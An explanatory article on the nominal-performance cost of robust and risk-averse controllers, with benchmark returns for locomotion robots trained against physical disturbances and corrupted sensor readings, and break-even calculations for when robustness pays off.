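# How much performance robust and risk-averse controllers give up, in benchmarks and in physical control

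## What is a robust controller, and how is the return it gives up measured?

A robust controller is a rule for steering a machine or process, designed to keep working when the world differs from its designers' model. Control engineers have long built such rules for aircraft and chemical plants. More recently, researchers have trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Robustness often reduces performance in ordinary conditions. For example, a robot that is ready for ice may also walk carefully on dry concrete. The measured loss depends a good deal on which two performance figures are compared.

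A controller, or policy, is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. For the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, the controller is a program that receives 123 numbers describing the robot's state and returns 37 numbers that command its joints, fifty times a second. In a simulator, each step also yields a reward, for instance for keeping to a commanded speed. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and researchers usually average it over many episodes.

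The simulator needs values for quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as the mass of each limb and the grip of the floor. The nominal model uses the best guess for each value and adds no disturbance. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark of robust learning methods, trained the G1 with friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.1 and limb masses multiplied by factors between 0.7 and 1.3. Such ranges define the uncertainty set, which contains the models or disturbances that a robust policy should withstand. Some of their tests went outside this set, to a friction coefficient of 0.1 and 1.5 times the mass, where the design does not guarantee robustness.

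Friction and mass are properties of the environment. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, also includes disturbances that corrupt what the policy observes or alter the action it sends. The definitions below also apply to those cases.

### What the policy optimises

Write J(π; P) for the expected return of policy π when the world behaves according to model P, and P₀ for the nominal model. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest return on the nominal model:

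$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi; P_0)$$

The robust problem replaces P₀ with the uncertainty set 𝒫:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; J(\pi; P)$$

Under this max-min objective, the best policy is the one whose lowest return across the models in the set is highest. The nominal model is in the set but has no special weight, so a policy's return on it affects the choice only if that is the policy's lowest return.

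It also matters whether the bad model can change during an episode. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark suite of simulated robots, distinguishes a model that stays fixed for the episode from one that an adversary picks anew at every step. For the G1, the first is a floor that is always slippery, and the second is a floor that turns slippery whenever a foot lands. Under idealised assumptions both versions give the same robust values, but most practical problems do not meet those assumptions.

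Few methods solve the max-min problem directly. Four families are common, and each departs from the nominal objective in its own way.

In adversarial training, the policy trains against a second learner that chooses disturbances to lower the policy's return. In the best-known version, RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning, 2017), this adversary pushes the simulated robot with forces of limited strength. The policy therefore trains mostly on situations it currently handles badly and gets little practice at undisturbed walking.

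Domain randomization redraws the simulator's physical parameters at random, typically for each episode, and trains one policy on all the draws. People often call the resulting policy robust, although the training maximises average return over the draws and doesn't search for the parameters that give the worst return.

Risk-averse objectives replace the mean return with a statistic of the bad outcomes. A common one is CVaR (conditional value at risk), the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.1, CVaR is the mean return over only the worst 10% of episodes.

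Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly uses a model to optimise a plan over a short horizon and applies only the first step of each plan. The robust version requires the plan to stay within its limits under every disturbance in the set, so the plan keeps a distance, called the back-off, from each limit. If the most profitable or fastest operation lies close to a limit, the back-off reduces profit or speed.

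### Nominal loss and protection benefit

Let π_nom be the policy optimised for the nominal model and π_rob the robust one. The nominal loss is what the robust policy gives up when the nominal model is correct:

$$L = J(\pi_{\text{nom}}; P_0) - J(\pi_{\text{rob}}; P_0)$$

The protection benefit is what it gains when a given disturbance turns the world into some other model P:

$$B(P) = J(\pi_{\text{rob}}; P) - J(\pi_{\text{nom}}; P)$$

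Each formula compares two policies on the same model. If π_nom is optimal, L cannot be negative. Learned policies are seldom optimal, however, and a negative measured loss means only that robust training happened to find a better policy than π_nom for normal conditions.

Control theorists usually measure costs instead of returns, which reverses the signs. The return given up then becomes the extra cost of a robust controller over the nominal one in the nominal setting, and *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) gives an upper bound on it. In *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025) studied linear systems whose noise has an uncertain distribution. Their robust policy cut worst-case costs significantly and lost virtually nothing when the nominal distribution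 was correct.

The nominal loss is different from the fall in a single policy's return between the nominal model and the worst one. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes capping that fall, for example at 10% of the nominal return. Limiting the fall is a reasonable goal, but the fall is a poor measure of how much return a controller gives up. A humanoid that stands still on every floor has almost no fall in return, yet it gives up nearly all the return it could have earned.

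A worse mistake is to subtract the robust policy's worst-case result from the nominal policy's nominal result. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues, 2025) optimises a distillation column that separates methanol from methyl formate. Engineers must fix the column's dimensions in advance, but operators can later adjust the heating and reflux (the share of condensed vapour sent back down the column). On a normalised scale, the robust design with the lowest operating cost guarantees a cost of at most 0.945 across 28 scenarios, while the best nominal design achieves 0.902 in the nominal scenario. Comparing these two figures makes the robust design look almost 5% more expensive to run, but once operators readjust it to nominal conditions, its operating cost is also 0.902 and the difference disappears. A real loss remained only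 for cheaper columns.

### Nominal, average and worst-case return

A policy has at least three returns worth reporting: the nominal return on P₀, the average return over the uncertainty set, and the worst-case return on the member of the set where the policy does worst. Policies can rank differently depending on which return is used.

Zouitine and colleagues trained several methods on simulated robots with three uncertain physical parameters, using ten runs per method. On the four-legged Ant, domain randomization averaged a return of 7,501 across the set of parameter values but 20 at the worst values. M2TD3, a method that pursues the max-min objective, had a lower average return, 5,577, but a higher worst-case return, 2,323.

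The results are less favorable on the two-legged HalfCheetah. TD3, a standard algorithm that Zouitine and colleagues trained on the reference model alone, had a worst-case return of −546 and an average return of 2,351. RARL raised the worst-case return to −212, but its average return was 207, so it is a poor choice unless the worst case is very common.

The comparison reports average and worst-case return but omits return on the reference model, so none of these figures measures nominal loss. The average is a bad substitute for the missing return. For example, HalfCheetah's floor friction ranges from 0.1 to 4.0, with a reference value of 0.4. More than nine tenths of that range lies above the reference, so a uniform average mostly describes floors with far more grip than the reference floor.

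### From the price of robustness to a trade-off curve

The idea of measuring how much performance a plan gives up for protection comes from operations research. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, studied linear programs in which a plan must satisfy constraints whose coefficients are known only roughly. Older methods protected the plan against every coefficient taking its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim let the planner assume a limit on how many coefficients go wrong together, and could then show how much the objective worsens with each increase in protection.

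Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, brought the question to sequential decisions. They objected that worst-case analysis can yield a policy that is mediocre under all possible parameters, and that the result depends heavily on an uncertainty set which modellers often choose ad hoc. Their remedy keeps both criteria. With P(π) for a policy's nominal performance and R(π) for its worst-case performance, they maximise

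$$\lambda P(\pi) + (1-\lambda) R(\pi)$$

for every weight λ between 0 and 1. When only the rewards are uncertain, an efficient algorithm traces the whole curve of policies that cannot improve on one criterion without losing on the other. The decision maker sees the curve before choosing a point on it. With uncertain transition probabilities the problem is harder, since the best compromise may depend on the path by which the system reached its present state.

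Their example is a machine that wears out. In each period the owner either replaces it at a known cost or keeps it running at a cost known only to within an interval. The purely nominal policy has a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28, while the purely robust policy has a nominal cost of 18.76 and a worst-case cost of 25.68. The robust policy therefore costs 1.97 more if the nominal costs are right and 3.60 less if every running cost is at the top of its interval.

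### The break-even frequency

Whether 1.97 is a lot to pay for 3.60 depends on how often the bad case comes up. Suppose that a fraction p of episodes takes place under one disturbed model P, and the rest under the nominal model. Choosing the robust policy loses L in the normal episodes and gains B in the disturbed ones, so the expected change in return is

$$pB - (1-p)L$$

Setting this to zero gives the break-even frequency, the share of episodes in which the disturbance must occur for the benefit to repay the loss:

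$$p^* = \frac{L}{L+B}$$

Suppose the nominal policy has a return of 100 in normal conditions and 20 in bad ones, and the robust policy has 85 and 70. The loss is 15 and the benefit is 50, so the two policies have the same average return when the share of bad episodes is p* = 15/65, or about 23%. If bad conditions make up 10% of episodes, the nominal policy averages 92 and the robust one 83.5. If they make up 40%, the averages are 68 and 79. A paper that tests both policies only in bad conditions would correctly report 70 against 20, but readers couldn't tell from that result that the nominal policy does better when only 10% of episodes are bad.

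For the worn machine, p* is 1.97/5.57, or about 35%. This calculation is valid because both policies have the same worst case, in which all running costs are at their upper limits. In general, each policy may have its own worst model, and the difference between two worst-case returns is then not a benefit under any single disturbance. If all policies share the same worst model, 1 − λ in the trade-off curve can be read as the probability that this model occurs.

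*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves, for problems that measure average reward per step over the long run, that at least one policy that is optimal for the nominal model has a worst-case return within a certain margin of the best robust policy's. The margin shrinks with the uncertainty set, so when the set is small, a robust policy can add little worst-case return. The result also limits how much return the best robust policy gives up on the nominal model. That model belongs to the set, so the policy earns at least its worst-case return there, and that worst-case return is within the margin of the nominal optimum. If a small uncertainty set nevertheless comes with a large measured loss, the training method is a more likely cause than robustness itself.

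The formula for p* is simple because it leaves a lot out. Real deployments have more than two conditions. With many, the robust policy pays off on average if

$$\sum_i p_i \,\bigl[J(\pi_{\text{rob}}; P_i) - J(\pi_{\text{nom}}; P_i)\bigr] > 0$$

where pᵢ is the frequency of condition i, and no single break-even number exists. Severity matters as much as frequency. If a milder disturbance gives the robust policy above a lead of only 5 points, it must occur in 75% of episodes to repay the same loss of 15. Outside the uncertainty set the benefit can be negative, and then no frequency is high enough.

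The formula also assumes that the owner cares only about expected return. Xu and Mannor tested their maintenance policies on 300 random draws of the running costs, uniform over the intervals. Policies close to the nominal end did well on mean cost but worse when the score heavily penalised large deviations. A risk-averse owner therefore had reason to accept a higher mean cost for protection, even though the nominal costs were correct on average.

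The most serious omission is harm that the reward does not count. A humanoid that falls in a simulator loses the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode, but a fall in a laboratory may also break a gearbox. Suppose, in the worked example, that bad conditions make only the nominal policy fall, and that the repair is equivalent to losing 400 points. The robust policy's benefit in bad conditions then rises from 50 to 450 points, and the break-even frequency of those conditions drops from 23% to about 3%. Many people would refuse to assign any number of points to a bystander's injury.

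One solution is to exclude such harm from the return and limit it separately. Chen and colleagues did this for a robot arm that opens a drawer, setting a limit on joint strain. Under conditions outside the training ranges, SPiDR, a method that penalises uncertain safety outcomes, had a 99.6% success rate, which a policy trained with domain randomization matched. SPiDR stayed within the strain limit in 84% of episodes, and the domain-randomized policy in none.

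## How much return do robust policies lose in simulated locomotion?

Most published comparisons of robust and ordinary policies use the same few robots, simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that computes joint movements and contacts with the ground. Hopper has one leg, Walker has two legs, HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner, and Ant has four legs. These four earn return mainly by moving forward, while HumanoidStandup starts on the ground and earns it by getting up.

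The uncertainty in these tests is about physical conditions such as mass, friction and external pushes. Reported losses range from nothing to about 90% of the average return. Much of this spread comes from how researchers trained the policies and which ones they compared, so it helps to understand the training methods before looking at the scores.

### How the methods train

Zouitine and colleagues built all their robust methods on TD3, which trains two kinds of neural network. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much return will follow from taking a given action in a given state. As the actor moves the robot, TD3 corrects the critic's estimates using the observed results, then adjusts the actor toward actions with higher estimated return. Ordinary TD3 does all of this training under the reference physics.

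Domain randomization keeps this procedure and draws mass and friction uniformly from their ranges before each episode. The policy doesn't observe the values.

RARL keeps the reference physics. At every time step, the policy chooses joint torques, its adversary chooses a force, and the simulator applies both. On Hopper, the adversary pushes the foot, and each of the force's two components can range from −3 to 3. Both networks learn during the same run. They are known to sometimes get stuck at a point where no small change helps either one, even though the policy is not the max-min solution.

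NR-MDP (noisy action robust Markov decision process) gives the adversary the same controls as the policy. The simulator executes a mixture of the policy's action a and the adversary's action ā:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \alpha\, a + (1-\alpha)\, \bar{a}$$

With α = 0.9, for instance, the adversary contributes a tenth of every command. The training keeps mass and friction fixed, so it prepares a robot for unreliable motors but not for a heavier body.

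M2TD3 (max-min TD3) searches over the physical parameters themselves. Its critic receives the masses and friction as an extra input p, so it can estimate the policy's return for any combination of them. In each update, the adversary first adjusts p in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate. The policy then adjusts its actions to raise the estimate at that p:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{p} \; Q(s, \pi(s), p)$$

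Of these methods, M2TD3 comes closest to the max-min objective for mass and friction.

### What the methods scored in RRLS

In RRLS, Zouitine and colleagues trained each method ten times on each of five tasks, using a different random seed and 5 million steps each time. They then ran each trained policy for five episodes at every point on a uniform grid over the ranges of the three uncertain parameters. They also published scores that set TD3 to 0 and M2TD3 to 1, but the table below gives raw returns because they are easier to interpret. Each cell shows the average return over the grid, followed by the worst-case return.

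| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2,600 / −124 | 2,351 / −546 | 733 / 69 | 100,533 / 64,577 | 2,965 / 114 |
| Domain randomization | 7,501 / 20 | 6,170 / 2,211 | 1,688 / 245 | 110,940 / 64,887 | 4,611 / 1,318 |
| M2TD3 | 5,577 / 2,323 | 4,001 / 2,032 | 1,193 / 274 | 109,598 / 71,901 | 4,311 / 2,214 |
| RARL | 4,651 / 960 | 207 / −212 | 276 / 170 | 104,765 / 67,822 | 2,493 / 360 |
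| NR-MDP | 4,198 / −745 | 1,389 / −819 | 340 / 6 | 92,972 / 48,318 | 1,501 / 16 |

These ranges are extremely wide. Ant's torso can weigh up to nine times its reference mass, and one of its front legs up to 75 times. Someone who expects errors of 20% in a robot's mass can learn little from an average over such bodies. Hopper's range also leaves out its normal body, because the range stops at a torso mass of 3.0 and the reference mass is 3.53.

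On Ant, M2TD3's average return is 1,923 points (26%) lower than that of domain randomization, but its worst-case return is 2,303 points higher. If some episodes take place at each policy's own worst setting and the rest at random points of the grid, M2TD3 has the higher expected return when more than 46% of episodes are at the worst setting.

The same calculation gives very different results on the other robots. On Walker, M2TD3 gives up 6.5% of the average return and gains 896 points in the worst case, so the break-even share is 25%. On Hopper, it gives up 495 points of average return to gain 29 in the worst case, which raises the share to 95%. On HalfCheetah, domain randomization does better on both measures. Zouitine and colleagues attribute this to the robot's natural balance, which keeps it upright even when mass and friction change, so preparing for the worst case brings little benefit.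 On HumanoidStandup, the break-even share is only 16%, but this figure is unreliable because M2TD3's worst-case lead is about 7,000 points and the standard deviation between runs is more than 24,000 for both methods.

RARL looks much worse. On Hopper, its average return is 276, against 733 for ordinary TD3, a loss of 62%. Its worst-case return is 170, against 69 for TD3. By the calculation above, worst settings would have to make up 82% of episodes for RARL to break even with TD3. Even then, domain randomization would be the better choice because it beats RARL on both measures.

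RARL has a better worst case than TD3 on all five tasks, but a lower average on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. In Zouitine and colleagues' table, RARL averages 4,651 on Ant and TD3 averages 2,600, although they write that HumanoidStandup is the only task where RARL's average is not below TD3's.

Some of RARL's deficit may come from slow learning. On Walker, TD3 and domain randomization improved steeply early in training, while RARL's return stabilised only near the end of the 5 million steps. A longer run might narrow the gap.

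NR-MDP is meant to be robust, but its worst-case return is lower than TD3's on every task, probably because it trained against unreliable motors and was then tested on altered bodies and floors. In a separate test, Zouitine and colleagues ran the trained policies against their own adversaries. NR-MDP's return on HalfCheetah was then 10,990, about eight times its average over the grid. Its undisturbed return is probably at least that high, because the adversary acts to reduce return. A policy that scores poorly in the table may therefore do very well under the reference physics.

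### Earlier studies that reported small losses

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, reported much better results for robust training. They modified MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimization), another actor-critic algorithm. Their robust agent acts only in the nominal environment. For each critic update, the algorithm computes the next state in three versions of the simulator, for example with three pole lengths, and uses the lowest of the three states' values. A "soft-robust" version uses their average.

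The researchers trained agents for 30,000 episodes on nine tasks, repeated each experiment five times and tested the agents on three parameter values absent from training. The robust agent outperformed the ordinary one on all nine tasks. For Cartpole Balance and Pendulum Swingup, they also plotted performance as conditions moved away from the nominal environment, and described the robust and soft-robust agents as "competitive" with the ordinary agent under nominal conditions. The plots give no exact returns, so a percentage loss can't be calculated. For the five tasks with legged robots, the study compares the agents only under altered physics, so its evidence of a small nominal loss on the cartpole and pendulum tasks can't be extended to locomotion.

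The size of the uncertainty set may explain part of the contrast with RRLS. Walker's thigh length varied between 0.225 and 0.25 metres in training, a difference of 11%. Theory predicts that a good robust policy loses little when the set is this small. Cartpole is a better test because its pole length ranged from 0.5 to 2.1 metres, and the robust agent still kept up. Balancing a pole may be easy enough that one policy can handle all these lengths well.

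Mankowitz and colleagues also tested whether the robust agent did better simply because it had seen more data, but tripling the ordinary agent's training episodes didn't help it. Domain randomization over the same three parameter values did worse than both robust versions on Cartpole and Pendulum, the reverse of most RRLS results. But the test values favoured training for the worst case. The Cartpole test poles measured 2.0 to 2.3 metres, at or beyond the long end of the training range, and the nominal pole was the shortest in the set. With a longer nominal pole, all three Cartpole agents performed about equally well.

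Derman, Mann and colleagues had already tested the soft-robust idea on similar tasks in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (2018). Their agent assigns each model in the uncertainty set a weight fixed in advance and optimises the weighted average. Training is ordinary if all the weight is on the nominal model, and the agent becomes more cautious as weight shifts to pessimistic models.

The Cart-Pole experiment used five pole lengths sampled around a nominal length of 0.3. The robust agent's return stayed steady as the length changed, but it was lower than the soft-robust agent's near the nominal length. On Pendulum, with ten masses sampled around a nominal value of 2, the robust agent solved the task less well than the others but was less sensitive to the change in mass. The soft-robust agent fell between the two extremes. With another set of weights, however, the soft-robust Cart-Pole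 agent performed much like the robust one, so the compromise depends on the weights. These results are also presented in graphs, so the loss can't be given as a percentage.

Robust agents lost return under nominal conditions in one study but not in the other, although both studies used nearly the same two tasks. They used different learning algorithms and parameter ranges, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Knowing only that an agent was trained to be robust is therefore not enough to predict a loss.

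Derman and colleagues also describe a one-step problem in which an agent chooses between a startup, a safe teaching job and an intermediate strategy. The startup pays 100,000 if it succeeds and loses 100,000 if it fails. The intermediate strategy pays 5,000 or loses 100, and the safe job pays 2,000 or nothing. All three have the same probability of success, nominally 0.8, and the uncertainty set contains 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8.

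At the nominal success probability, the expected payoffs are 60,000 for the startup, 3,980 for the intermediate strategy and 1,600 for the safe job. Compared with the startup, the safe job gives up 97% of the expected payoff and the intermediate strategy gives up 93%. At a success probability of 0.1, the expected payoffs are -80,000 for the startup, 410 for the intermediate strategy and 200 for the safe job.

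The max-min choice is therefore the intermediate strategy, which beats the safe job at all five probabilities. Soft-robust training leads to the same choice, because the main set of weights implies an average success probability of about 0.37. Yet in the experiment the robust agent earned less than the soft-robust agent under nominal conditions. The max-min objective doesn't require that additional loss, so it probably came from how the agent learned. The 93% loss does result from protecting against failure, but its size depends on payoffs chosen to make failure ruinous.

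### Nominal returns in recent papers

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) reports the return of robust and ordinary methods under nominal physics, which the earlier studies left out. Its method, AD-RRL, builds on PolyGRAD, an algorithm that trains a policy partly on imagined episodes. A diffusion model generates these episodes by gradually removing noise from random data. AD-RRL steers this process toward episodes with low return and trains the policy on them, which approximates optimising CVaR, the mean of the worst outcomes. It limits how strongly it steers, which is meant to keep the imagined episodes plausible.

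They also tested CPPO, which adds a CVaR constraint to the standard algorithm PPO, and DR-PPO, which is PPO with domain randomization. All agents trained for 1.5 million steps. The table gives each robust method's nominal loss as a percentage of its standard counterpart's return. A negative figure means the robust method did better.

| Robust method and ordinary partner | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Inverted pendulum |
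|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL against PolyGRAD | 2.0% | −6.4% | −24.9% | 0% |
| CPPO against PPO | 13.4% | 9.8% | −14.3% | 2.0% |
| DR-PPO against PPO | 22.8% | −0.9% | −25.9% | 0% |

In a fifth task, Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. All returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better. AD-RRL's return was 11% closer to zero than PolyGRAD's, and CPPO's was 17% further from zero than PPO's. Domain randomization lowered PPO's return from −5.17 to −15.80.

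Most of these differences could be due to chance. On Hopper, PPO's mean return is 2,999 with a standard error of 432, and DR-PPO's is 2,316 with a standard error of 482, so the gap of 683 points is barely larger than the combined standard error. Across all five tasks, only two of the fifteen differences exceed twice their combined standard error, domain randomization's loss and AD-RRL's gain, both on Reacher. The results for the three locomotion robots are compatible with no loss, but those for CPPO and DR-PPO on Hopper are also compatible with a loss of 20% or more.

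Foffano and colleagues conclude that their training does not sacrifice nominal performance for robustness. This is fair as a comparison with PolyGRAD. However, their method's 25% lead over PolyGRAD on Walker under nominal conditions mainly shows that PolyGRAD was far from optimal there. The nominal loss relative to the best possible policy could still be substantial.

When mass, friction and gravity were altered, AD-RRL generally held up better than PolyGRAD, including on Hopper, where PolyGRAD had been slightly ahead under nominal physics. Extreme changes also reduced AD-RRL's returns, while ordinary PPO was surprisingly stable. These returns appear only as curves, so the break-even frequency remains unknown.

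M2TD3 did very badly in this comparison, with a nominal return of 362 on Hopper. We can't calculate how much nominal return it lost, because Foffano and colleagues didn't run ordinary TD3. But in RRLS, M2TD3 averaged 1,193 on Hopper across a wide range of bodies and floors, after more than three times as many training steps. Robustness itself is therefore unlikely to explain a return of 362 under normal conditions.

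Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, offer better evidence that the training procedure matters. A robustness budget sets the size of their uncertainty set by limiting how far the probabilities of the next state may differ from the nominal ones. They trained one version of PPO with a large, fixed budget and another, "self-paced" version with a budget that started small and grew as the policy learned to handle it.

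Their physics tests multiplied each parameter by a random factor. In the mildest test, the factor lay between 0.9 and 1.1, which is close to nominal conditions. The fixed-budget policy had a return of 529 on Hopper, against 1,083 for ordinary PPO (a 51% loss), and 477 on Walker, against 1,625 (a 71% loss). Its return was 3% higher than PPO's on HalfCheetah and practically equal on Humanoid.

On Hopper and Walker, the fixed-budget policy also had a lower return than PPO at every level of physics change tested. With changes of up to 50%, its return was 267 against PPO's 416 on Hopper, and 293 against 611 on Walker. Its average return would therefore have been lower than PPO's however often such changes occurred.

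The self-paced policy outperformed PPO on all four robots. In the mildest test, its return was 18% higher on Hopper, 24% higher on Walker and 59% higher on HalfCheetah. The gradual increase evidently avoided most of the loss in return, perhaps because the policy learned more easily from a small set, or because the schedule kept the budget small whenever the policy did poorly, so that it gave up less return but also became less robust. PPO may also have been a weak baseline. Its Hopper return of 1,083 is far below the 2,999 that Foffano and colleagues measured for PPO under nominal physics, and a 10% change in physics seems too small to explain the whole difference.

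Gu and colleagues tested OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, on Ant with changing wind and gravity that varied between about one and two times the Earth's. They also tested it on Hopper while changing the lengths of its torso and foot during learning. In both cases, OMPO's return was considerably lower than under stable conditions. Without an ordinary policy for comparison, this drop doesn't show how much return OMPO gives up under nominal conditions.

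Some of their other experiments suggest that training with disturbances can even help. PCRPO, an algorithm that pursues return while respecting safety limits, did better on Walker when trained with disturbances than without them. PPO policies trained with noisy rewards on HalfCheetah also sometimes had higher returns in tests without disturbances.

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) likewise reports that its policies preserve performance under the training conditions and improve it when the dynamics change. Its method steers simulated episodes toward low returns but keeps the dynamics close to the nominal model, to avoid the pessimism of preparing for every possible model.

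Another experimental design removes the nominal loss before the test. For the Cartpole comparison in *DR-SAC* (2025), all agents, robust and ordinary, first trained until they averaged a return of 500 in the nominal environment. With moderately strong observation noise, the robust agent DR-SAC then did over 75% better than two ordinary algorithms. Because all agents started with the same nominal return, the whole difference is protection benefit. The design works only if the robust method can reach that return, which isn't guaranteed. In the same work, an older robust method, RFQI, performed poorly on Pendulum even without disturbances, and on LunarLander it did worse than its ordinary counterpart.

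Robustness can also be added when a trained policy is used, without changing the policy itself. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from ordinary policies for Hopper and Reacher and adds a planner that prepares for distorted predictions of what will happen next. The experiments compare the original policy, the policy with a planner that uses undistorted predictions, and the full robust version, with five seeds each. Planning can raise return even without robustness, so comparing the two planners under nominal physics, with the same learned policy, isolates the return lost to pessimism.

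## What do policies trained against corrupted sensor readings lose when the readings are clean?

The tests so far changed the robot's body, its floor or the forces on it. A robot can also fail because its sensors are wrong. If a gyroscope shows more forward lean than there is, a balancing policy will overcorrect, and the robot may fall. Researchers can train policies to withstand such errors. The nominal loss is the return such a policy gives up when every reading is accurate.

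### How wrong the readings may be

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalised the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, an adversary shows the policy a false state instead of the robot's true state, and the policy chooses its action from the false one. The simulator then computes the reward and the next state from the true state, using nominal physics.

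Hopper's policy receives 11 sensor readings, which the software puts on a common scale. At every step, the adversary may choose new shifts for these readings, in any combination, as long as each shift is at most a budget ε. The usual budgets are 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant.

Finding the strongest adversary for a fixed policy is a reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained adversaries this way in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. One adversary made an ordinary HalfCheetah policy run backwards, lowering its return from 7,117 to −660. Stronger adversaries than those tested may exist, so the returns under attack reported below are only the lowest that any tested adversary achieved.

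### Four defences

All four defences build on PPO in these robot experiments. SA-PPO, from the 2020 work, adds a penalty for changing the action when the reading changes slightly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda \; \mathbb{E}_s \Bigl[ \max_{\|\hat{s}-s\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\bigr) \Bigr]$$

D measures how far apart the two action distributions are, and λ is the regularization weight. At λ = 0 this is ordinary PPO. As λ grows, the policy reacts less to small changes in its readings, whether or not those changes are real. If λ were extremely large, a policy that ignored the readings would have the lowest loss.

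RADIAL, introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), penalises harmful changes of action more selectively. It computes bounds on the policy network's possible outputs for any reading within the budget, then evaluates PPO's loss on the most pessimistic combination, in which better-than-average actions have their lowest possible probability and worse-than-average actions their highest. The training loss is κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times the pessimistic one, so a lower κ means more protection.

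Two policies can respond equally smoothly to their readings and still differ in how much an error hurts them, for instance if one walks along the edge of a cliff. WocaR-RL, which Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, introduced, therefore trains a second critic to estimate the return under attack. For each next state, this critic assumes the worst action into which a false reading could trick the policy:

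$$Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[ r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} Q_{\text{wc}}(s',a') \Bigr]$$

The policy learns to raise both its estimated return under attack and its ordinary estimated return. One weight controls how much the return under attack matters, and another controls the strength of a smoothness penalty like SA-PPO's. The penalty is weighted more heavily in states where a bad action would greatly reduce the return.

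ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), from the 2021 work, trains a policy against an adversary, as RARL does, but the adversary corrupts the sensor readings instead of pushing the robot. The policy and adversary networks take turns learning. ATLA has no λ unless the SA-PPO penalty is added, and it needs more training steps than the other methods because the adversary must also be trained.

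### What the original experiments found

The 2021 experiments cover all four robots. Each cell below gives the clean return, the lowest return under attack and, in brackets, the clean loss relative to PPO, which is negative where the policy did better. "Memory" means an LSTM, a network that retains information about earlier readings.

| Policy | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
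| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 (−17%) | 4,487 / 2,908 (0%) | 3,632 / 3,028 (49%) | 4,292 / 2,511 (25%) |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 (19%) | 3,138 / 2,213 (30%) | 5,417 / 2,170 (24%) | 4,894 / 33 (14%) |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 (3%) | 2,785 / 1,259 (38%) | 5,609 / −886 (21%) | 5,696 / −513 (0%) |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 (−10%) | 3,920 / 3,219 (12%) | 5,766 / 2,485 (19%) | 5,612 / 716 (1%) |
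| ATLA with memory and SA penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 (−4%) | 3,842 / 3,239 (14%) | 6,157 / 4,806 (13%) | 5,359 / 3,765 (6%) |

How much SA-PPO loses on clean readings depends on the robot. Its return doesn't drop on Hopper or Walker, but it halves on HalfCheetah. If an adversary attacks some share of episodes and adapts to whichever policy is in use, SA-PPO matches PPO's average return on HalfCheetah when that share is 49%, while ATLA with memory and the penalty matches it at only 15%. On Ant, the shares are 29% and 7%.

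ATLA's results depend heavily on memory. Without it, ATLA loses between 14% and 30% of PPO's clean return on every robot. With it, ATLA's clean return is still 12% lower on Walker and 19% lower on HalfCheetah than that of PPO without memory. But compared with PPO using the same memory network, ATLA's clean return is 14% higher on Hopper, 41% higher on Walker, 3% higher on HalfCheetah and 1% lower on Ant. The apparent losses on Walker and HalfCheetah therefore come from the change of network, although ATLA's longer training may also have helped it.

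Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies for each setting and reported results only for the one with median robustness, so a difference of a few percent on clean readings may be due to which run they picked.

Adversarial errors are also much more damaging than ordinary sensor noise. With uniform random noise within the same budget, plain PPO still had a return of 5,486 on HalfCheetah, against 3,619 for SA-PPO, so such noise would not justify using SA-PPO there. But on Walker, the same noise reduced PPO's return to 3,007, while SA-PPO's was 4,867.

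In the earlier 2020 experiments, SA-PPO sometimes did much better than PPO on clean readings. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot with 376 readings, its clean return was 6,401 or 6,624, depending on how the researchers computed the penalty, against 5,271 for PPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty can help learning in tasks with many readings. A cruder defence, training PPO on readings that an adversary had corrupted in half of all steps, cut its clean Hopper return from 3,168 to 174 and its lowest return under attack from 733 to 42. Since the policy did worse both with and without attacks, its loss on clean readings came from failed training and brought no protection.

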